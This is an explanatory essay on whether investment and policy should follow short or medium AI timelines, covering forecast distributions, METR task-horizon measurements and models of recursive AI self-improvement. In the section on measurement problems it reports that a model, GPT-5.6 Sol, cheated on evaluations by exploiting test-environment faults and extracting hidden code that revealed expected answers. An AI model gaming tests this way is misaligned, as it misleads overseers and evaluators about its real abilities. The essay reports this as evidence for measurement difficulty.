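# Should investment and policy follow AI timelines of months or of five to ten years?

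## What a timeline is and where a date enters a decision

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. A careful forecaster gives it as a probability distribution over possible dates, though in conversation people usually name a single year. Timelines were once the concern of a small group of researchers, but they now affect how many chips an AI developer orders, what an investor will pay for a share in a data centre, and whether a government thinks it has time for another inquiry before it legislates.

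Informed people disagree widely about the date. Some hold a short timeline, which here means arrival within months to about two years. Others hold a medium timeline of five to ten years, and many expect it to take longer.

Among forecasters with short timelines, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its dates earlier on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, a system so good that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of human-level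 AI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent the same month. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks an automated researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, written in spring 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median date of 2038, slightly beyond the medium range, and cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as readily as a person does. An expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a later median of 2050, which Lee (2026) sets beside the shorter forecasts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The technology writer Ramez Naam also argued against an imminent arrival in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published on 21 November 2026, on the grounds that AI does far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends imply. Even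 among people who fear AI, the consensus is that extreme risks are more likely to be a few years off than months away, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in April 2025 that "long" timelines have become "crazy short" (Toner (2025), in *Rising Tide*, her newsletter). Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years and that preparation should therefore begin. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years and thought preparation was a waste of effort. One 2016 post used 8,500 words to defend the claim that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10 percent. By January 2026, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity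 that follows AI closely, was listing Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known sceptics, among those who expect AI to be able to replicate a human worker in about ten years.

A reader who replied to Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that long timelines had shortened only in technology circles. The reader said a roomful of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI could soon do their jobs. This is a fair limit on the claim, but it doesn't show whether the people who changed their minds were right to. The shift matters for planning because many power plants, treaties and research careers take about ten years to produce results, so a ten-year timeline no longer justifies doing nothing.

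### What exactly is supposed to arrive

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that does most cognitive work at or above the human level, but forecasters set different thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The expert panel with the 2050 median used a stricter definition, under which AGI must outperform professionals in the top tenth of their fields at non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The last prediction in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October 2026, is "AGI 2027". As Lee points out, the prediction comes without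 a definition, so nobody will be able to say in a year whether it came true.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, whatever the system scores on any test. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term in 2016, meant a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ord looks for civilisation-scale change, such as AI that doubles the global rate of technological progress or leaves half of all people permanently unemployable. He grants that the boundary is blurred, and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't name the step at which they entered it, yet they had good reason to rope themselves together beforehand. The comparison holds for planning from a distance but helps less with a contract or law that has to take effect on a particular day.

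Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasts often run together:

- **Capability**: a system with the ability in question exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment**: businesses and the public use that ability in widespread products and everyday workflows.
- **Transformation**: the effects begin to show at scale in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

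Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast transformation, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

People disagree about how long the gaps between these events will last. American factories gained measurably from electricity only two to four decades after they began adopting it. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and a sufficiently able AI might help its owner deploy it. The ChatGPT figure is much better evidence of how fast people can take up a new tool than of how fast firms reorganise their work around one, and the gains from electricity were delayed by that reorganisation. Ord, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, compares a newly trained superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate. He thinks the system might need six months to 20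 years, depending on the job, to match a senior professional.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the time between AGI and an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. He gives a 25 percent chance that this gap is less than two years, 50 percent that it is less than ten and 75 percent that it is less than fifty. On those figures, even if AGI came in 2028, there would be an even chance that the system that remakes the economy would arrive after 2038.

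A forecast date can depend heavily on the event being forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap reflects how the questions were worded, not an expected delay in deployment. Even so, it would be badly misleading to treat either figure as "the experts' date for AI".

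### One forecast, several dates

Even if everyone agrees on the event, one number can't capture a forecaster's beliefs about its date, because the distribution is skewed. The event can't arrive earlier than today, but it could arrive very late or never, so the curve rises quickly to a peak and then trails off for decades. The figures below are invented to show the shape.

| Period of arrival | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
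|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Year 2 | 14% | 24% |
| Year 3 | 10% | 34% |
| Year 4 | 8% | 42% |
| Year 5 | 8% | 50% |
| Years 6–10 | 20% (4% a year) | 70% |
| Years 11–20 | 14% | 84% |
| Years 21–30 | 6% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

The mode, median and 80 percent interval here all describe one person's belief about the arrival date. The mode is the most likely year, here year 2. The median is the point by which arrival is as likely as not, here the end of year 5. The 80 percent interval leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, and runs from the end of year 1 to the end of year 30.

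So "AGI in two years" can mean several things. Someone with the beliefs in the table might say it because year 2 is the most likely single year, even though they think there is a 76 percent chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of that year. A second person might mean that two years is their median, so they see an even chance of AGI by then. A third might mean that two years is the earliest date they take seriously, the near end of their 80 percent interval, which implies a 10 percent chance of AGI by then. If two years were the far end, the chance would be 90 percent.

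Real statements show the same ambiguity. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. This claim is about the early tail of a distribution and is compatible with a median some years away. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was clearer in early 2025, when he gave two points on his distribution, saying that powerful AI was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030.

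Listeners tend to drop such qualifications. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point after which they can complain that nothing has happened. Many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, although its authors offered it as an illustration. When they published it, they expected a superhuman programmer to arrive about a year and a half later than it does in the story.

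### From a date to a decision

Anyone who has to commit money or effort faces a narrower question than when AI will arrive. They need to know how likely it is to arrive before the commitment has done its work. For a policy, the relevant length is the lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and the measure taking effect. For an investment it is the holding period, meaning how long the investor can or must wait before needing the money back. If *T* is the time until arrival and *L* is the lead time or holding period, the decision needs

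P(*T* ≤ *L*),

the probability that arrival comes within *L*. In the table above this is the right-hand column. The median supplies the answer only where *L* happens to equal the median, and then the answer is always one half.

This example uses three commitments: a department's one-year budget, a chip that its owner expects to pay for itself over five years, and a fund that locks up its investors' money for ten. It also uses three invented forecasts, the first of which is the one in the table. The second has the same five-year median but is narrow, with arrival equally likely in years 4, 5, 6 and 7 and impossible in any other year. The third has a median of two years, with a 25 percent chance of arrival within one year, 80 percent within five and 90 percent within ten.

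| Chance that arrival comes first | Wide forecast, median 5 years | Narrow forecast, median 5 years | Short forecast, median 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year budget | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Five-year chip | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Ten-year fund | 70% | 100% | 90% |

The two forecasters who share a median agree only about the chip. One sees a real chance of arrival within the budget year and thinks the fund may well close before anything happens, while the other rules out both. Moving from the wide forecast to the short one changes the odds by 15 points for the budget, 30 for the chip and 20 for the fund. With these numbers, the chip's owner has the most reason to care which of these two forecasts is right. An official who would already act on a 10 percent chance within the year doesn't need to know.

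How the payoff is spread over time also matters. The chip earns something every year. If arrival is equally likely at any moment within a given year, the wide forecast implies that the chip will work for an average of about 3.65 years before arrival, even though there is a 50% chance that arrival comes before its five years are up. A fund that returns most of its money at the end will not yet have returned most of it if arrival comes first. The budget comes up for renewal in twelve months, when its holder will know more and can easily change course.

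The decision also depends on how the arrival of advanced AI would affect a commitment's value, which it could raise or destroy. Advanced AI might make existing chips more valuable, or it might design better ones that make the old ones worthless. In the simplest case, work is worthless if it comes too late. Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book, which in his experience takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. This may underestimate the value of a late book, but it shows why a project can be worth doing despite a fairly large chance that AI will overtake it.

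A chance well below one half can also justify action. Ord's example is a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. A commenter on the forum copy of *broad timelines* goes further and argues that most people should concentrate on worlds where AI arrives early, partly because those worlds are more dangerous and effort there makes more difference. Ord accepts some extra weight on early dates but suspects that people already working on AI risk may be giving them too much. They disagree mainly about how much good an hour of work does in each world, and two people can disagree about that even if they agree on every number in the table.

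The probability also has to be for the event that matters to the decision. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before anyone sells it widely. They would tie labour policy to observed economic effects, which leave more time to adjust. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, people recommended very different policies if they had different definitions of AGI in mind or expected more or less time to prepare.

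An investor can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the capability arrives in year 2, the short forecast's median, but customers take another four years to pay for it at scale. A chip bought today reaches the end of its five-year life before that money comes in, so its owner loses on the investment even though the forecast of AGI was correct.

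## The evidence for transformative AI within months or two years

People who expect transformative AI within two years rely mainly on two arguments. The first is that the length of tasks AI models can complete has doubled every few months. The second is that AI now does part of the work of AI research, so progress could get faster still. On the first trend alone, a model could do a month of a programmer's work between early 2027 and early 2028. That would matter a great deal to software firms, but it would fall well short of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters who expect that larger change within two years are mostly counting on AI speeding up AI research.

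### How METR measures task horizons

Forecasters rely heavily on the trend in AI models' task horizons published by METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A model's task horizon, which METR calls a time horizon, is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

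The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, starts with people. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simplified notation the curve is

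P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

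| Model | METR added it to its chart | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |
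| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range |

The first four rows come from METR's January re-estimate (METR, 2026), which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had raised recent values by up to about a fifth.

The speed of the trend depends on the starting date. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days. It doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. Part of this speed comes from the choice of tasks, since METR's older task set gave 165 and 109 days for the last two periods. Most people now quote a doubling time of four months, or about 120 days, which lies between the extremes.

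### From 16 hours to a month of work

In March 2026, METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. From 16 hours, it would take about 3.4 doublings to reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) and about seven to reach a year (about 2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
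| Seven months | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |

The choice of doubling time shifts the projected date of a month-long horizon by little more than a year, but it shifts the date of a year-long horizon by more than two years, which is enough to put it outside the short-timeline range.

These dates are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so the calculation starts at the limit of what METR can measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it rates at eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

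If the horizon doubles every four months, the uncertainty in Claude Opus 4.6's interval shifts the forecast for month-long tasks by 15 months. If the model's true horizon in February 2026 was 5 hours, such tasks come within reach in October 2027. If it was 66 hours, they came within reach in July 2026. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

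Cheating by models has made the time horizon even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model exploiting faults in the test environment more often than it had caught any public model evaluated the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treats such runs, and METR endorses neither figure.

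Even a perfectly measured month-long horizon would describe a limited kind of ability. At a 50 percent success rate, the model would fail half of its month-long tasks, and an employer who couldn't tell which half would have to check all the work. The human times come from people new to the project, and an experienced employee might need far less time. METR also chooses tasks that a computer can score, and performance dropped substantially when its researchers judged the work as a whole instead.

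Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tried to address some of these problems in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that METR published on 20 November, by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

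So the horizon trend is good evidence that AI will soon do long, well-specified programming jobs, but weak evidence about work that can't be graded automatically. Much of AI research is work of that kind, which matters for the feedback argument.

### How AI research could speed itself up

The argument has four steps:

1. AI models write code, run experiments and propose ideas, so a research team gets more done.
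2. The team finds algorithmic improvements sooner. An algorithmic improvement lets a developer reach the same level of ability with less training compute.
3. With the compute it already has, the developer trains a better model.
4. The better model does more of the research, and the process starts again from a higher level.

People often call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they use the term for different things. Two METR researchers found that some apply it to any feedback from a model's ability to its successor's, some only to feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to a process that runs without people (METR, 2026). The significance of a headline saying that RSI has begun therefore depends on which definition it uses.

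In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper led from METR, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI can produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers, the stock of chips and every other outside input stays fixed. This is different from full automation. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. In the paper's models it might not, because the difficulty of finding further improvements could grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

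80,000 Hours described two reasons why automated programming might speed up research only modestly. First, AI companies do much besides write software, so even if programming were free and instant, some other part of the process would soon limit their pace. Second, researchers find the easy improvements first, so a company may need more and more AI help just to maintain its pace. On this view, a developer whose models write 95 percent of its code could be moving no faster than before.

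### What AI developers measure about themselves

AI developers have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff wrote the first Claude's code by hand, then used chatbots for short snippets, and later used agents that edit entire files. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads when it does the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they were rating their own contribution.

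In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own tests. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

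The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents also rose, from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart from OpenAI's report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. Willison guesses that the jump near the end of that period came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Cunningham and colleagues also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

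All of these figures are compatible with fast or slow research. The share of work that Claude leads measures who does the work. Spending is an input, and a company that expects a breakthrough may spend heavily before it knows what it will get. A timeline depends on how much sooner the next model arrives, and the evidence on that is thinner. In a survey reported in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated 1.4 to 2 times. People are poor judges of their own productivity gains, and Cunningham and colleagues think the Anthropic figure is very likely too high.

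The models did less well on a real training problem. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Its contributors made the training 33 times faster over 82 successive steps. METR estimated that a further one percent gain takes about 16 hours of a person's work, or $2,500, much of it spent on ideas that fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that in July 2026 METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 and an already well-optimised starting point from March, and that the models made only small gains.

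Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. It quickly picks the low fruit, but it is unclear how much of the remaining fruit only a person can reach. If agents mainly find easy improvements, a developer who starts using them gets a burst of progress that then tails off. The speedrun result is consistent with this, but it was a hard test because contributors had already found most of the easy gains before it began.

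### METR's inspection of Anthropic

The best evidence available in September suggested that AI was accelerating AI research, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, again reported no sustained twofold acceleration. In a preliminary evaluation for that card, METR (2026) examined whether the new model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

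Six weeks later, on 5 November, METR published the more striking results of a longer investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after 11 weeks with the company's internal data. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Luisa Rodriguez, summarises the main findings. METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

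The finding depends partly on models that the public can't use. METR plotted the test scores of every model Anthropic had built, including three internal ones that outperform anything on sale, and the slope about doubled around October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone with only the public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He says the earlier estimate in the Opus 5.5 card was an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, so the two assessments are closer than "no twofold acceleration" and "twice as fast" suggest.

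METR considered other explanations for the speed-up and ruled out additional compute. It thought a round of hiring, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but couldn't explain why it has lasted.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who wasn't speaking for the investigation, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. That reading is plausible but uncertain. Taken literally, 80 percent of a doubling means AI raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, just below the threshold, and the range around the estimate extends well above and below that.

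A more serious difficulty is that outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. An independent group with 11 weeks of access is more credible than a company's survey of its own staff, but readers still have to take the 80 percent figure, on which the feedback argument depends, largely on trust.

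The doubled pace also applies to tasks that are easy to measure. If it applied to all tasks and lasted, an event that looked four years away at the old pace would be two years away. If it applies only to coding, mathematics and similar work, an automated programmer would arrive sooner, but timelines for the rest of the economy would shorten much less.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

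A company can work twice as fast without being at the start of a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that separates the two. It uses elasticities: the elasticity of an output to an input is the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by one percent. In its basic form the condition is

*s* + *a* × *c* > 1.

Here *s* is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, *a* is the effect of AI capability on discovery, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. The product *a* × *c* is the effect that better algorithms have on discovery by making AI more capable. If *s* + *a* × *c* is above one, each advance speeds up the next enough to keep progress accelerating. If it's below one, progress slows unless people add more researchers or chips.

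Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so the paper rearranges the condition into three that are easier to estimate:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the ratio of how fast algorithms improve to how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets the ratio at 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

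Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported is accurate, and AI gave no help at the start, then each point raised productivity by about 9 percent (1.09^16 ≈ 4). This is below the threshold, so the paper concludes, with many caveats, that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining.

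That answer is sensitive to its inputs. The paper lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of building a model. If that figure replaces the tripling and everything else stays the same, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to around 7 percent, which the observed 9 percent would exceed. In the other direction, a twofold productivity gain, at the top of METR's survey range, works out to only about 4 percent a point. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the authors think the return to each point is rising.

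A loop below the threshold can still speed things up considerably. The paper's central figures put the loop's strength at about 0.6 (9 percent divided by 15 percent). Very roughly, an initial improvement leads to a second one 0.6 times the size of the original, a third 0.36 times the original, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. A loop that eventually dies down might therefore produce a large but finite acceleration of the sort METR estimates at Anthropic.

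*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a separate model, similarly warns against inferring the loop's state from its speed. It defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above one, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass one before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid while it is still below one. Anyone waiting for a visible surge may therefore notice the loop late.

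A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which end once AI has improved the parts it is good at. If training has two stages of equal cost and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half, because the other stage costs the same as before. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can at most become twice as fast.

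Compute could be the tightest limit. Testing new ideas requires chips, which a clever model can't produce immediately, and some algorithms may show their benefits only in very large training runs. Data could also run short. The paper also cites political barriers such as local opposition, which stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in America in the first three months of 2026.

The acceleration could also be narrow. The loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, and these are unusually easy to train because a computer can check the result. Mathematics and software might then advance quickly while management, medicine and most other work improved at roughly the old rate. METR's November finding that models can't yet design a useful evaluation supports this view, but not conclusively, since a narrow system might discover a better method of learning that works in every field.

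In their note on the paper, two METR researchers find none of these obstacles overwhelming and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. This seems right, because the calibration is too loose to support a confident forecast of either a take-off or a fizzle. A real possibility of such an acceleration already matters to someone with a two-year holding period or lead time.

### What forecasters made of it

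The November report moved many people's forecasts. In *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published by Nextgov on 19 November, experts say that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and may be creating a runaway loop. That date is the early end of a range, not a median. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

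Expectations had been much lower. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 percent. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. By May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

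The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts first later, then earlier. *AI 2027* named 2027 as the year for fully autonomous coding, though its authors said that this was a "most likely" guess and that some of them had longer timelines. By January 2026 the project had moved its dates later, as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. One reason was that its first model had not accounted for how improvements tend to get harder to find. Including this added one to two years, according to 80,000 Hours. In its November 2026 update, the project reversed the move and forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Such a researcher would also have to be able to program, so the forecast implies an automated coder by then.

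A single missing term moved the date by up to two years, which is the full length of a short timeline. That is a reason for caution, and for not counting the November statements as separate pieces of evidence. Most of the people who made them had read the same report on the same company, and none of those outside METR and Anthropic had seen the parts that Anthropic removed.

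## The evidence for five to ten years or longer

People who expect transformative AI in five to ten years or later rely on four arguments: today's models lack some important abilities; supplies of chips, power and money may not keep growing fast enough; faster AI research may not lead to further acceleration; and organisations take years to put a new technology to use. The first three would each delay the capability itself. Slow adoption would mostly delay the effects, so it does little to address worries about what a developer might do with a system it hasn't released.

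### What the longer forecasts predict

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the panel behind the 2050 median. It also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked how likely most panellists were to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it happened at all. The median expert answered 80 percent and 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

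The 2050 date leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Someone who held both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 percent (half of 80 percent), so their even-odds date would be after 2050.

The strict definition also pushes the date back, because AI must master *every* mainly non-physical occupation to meet it. An AI that had taken over AI research but couldn't match the best judges or therapists wouldn't count. The definition explains only part of the difference from the forecast by the AI Futures Project, which also covers the automation of all white-collar work but says it could come before 2028.

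The panel's date may be too late. The institute wrote in another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel also answered about six months before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

The dates are much earlier on Metaculus, a forecasting site where anyone can submit a prediction. On 26 July 2026, the community forecast was 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Toby Ord's Forethought essay also includes a forecast for the full automation of remote work from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI.

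| Forecaster | Event | Central date | When forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and doubles the rate of technological progress | 2038 | Spring 2026 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Before spring 2026 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | April–May 2026 |
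| Expert panel | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | April–May 2026 |

All six forecasts predate METR's November report, so they don't show that the forecasters considered its evidence and rejected it. Some also allow for an early date. Ord's 80 percent interval runs from three to 100 years, so he gives a one-in-ten chance of arrival before about spring 2029.

### Abilities that models still lack

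Sceptics used to support this argument with test scores, and results in 2026 have overtaken many of those claims. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

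Scores on the ARC-AGI tests, which require a system to work out unfamiliar rules, followed a similar course. On ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard conditions. Arguments that AGI is far off because scores on FrontierMath or ARC-AGI-2 are low rely on old data.

The better version of the argument concerns abilities that such tests hardly measure. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI is about a decade away, in part because models can't keep learning as an employee does. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy reported in September 2026. If LeCun is right, we can't predict a date by extrapolating from today's models,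 because the method that will work doesn't exist yet.

The best evidence on reliability comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), Naam examines how often OpenAI's models finished a task without human help. They did so 86 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam puts their 80 percent horizon, the length of task they can finish 80 percent of the time, at about 15 minutes, with little change over the first seven months of 2026. He extrapolates from benchmark scores to a horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. The *AI 2027* scenario projected a horizon of 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times the 15 minutes in OpenAI's records.

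Small failure rates matter because research consists of many steps. If a model succeeds at each 15-minute step 86 percent of the time, and any failure ruins the job, it will finish a five-hour job of 20 steps only about 5 percent of the time. Real agents do better because they notice and fix some of their errors. OpenAI's agents completed some four-to-eight-hour tasks with no help.

That result also points to a weakness in Naam's comparison. If success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in the success rate moves the 80 percent horizon a long way. Researchers might also step in when a model would have recovered by itself, or give it harder jobs as it improves, and either would hold the measured horizon down. Naam accepts that he isn't comparing like with like. In his November follow-up, he found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than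 the forecasts implied. The gap is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one month's data, but researchers' interventions and choice of tasks could have affected the whole period.

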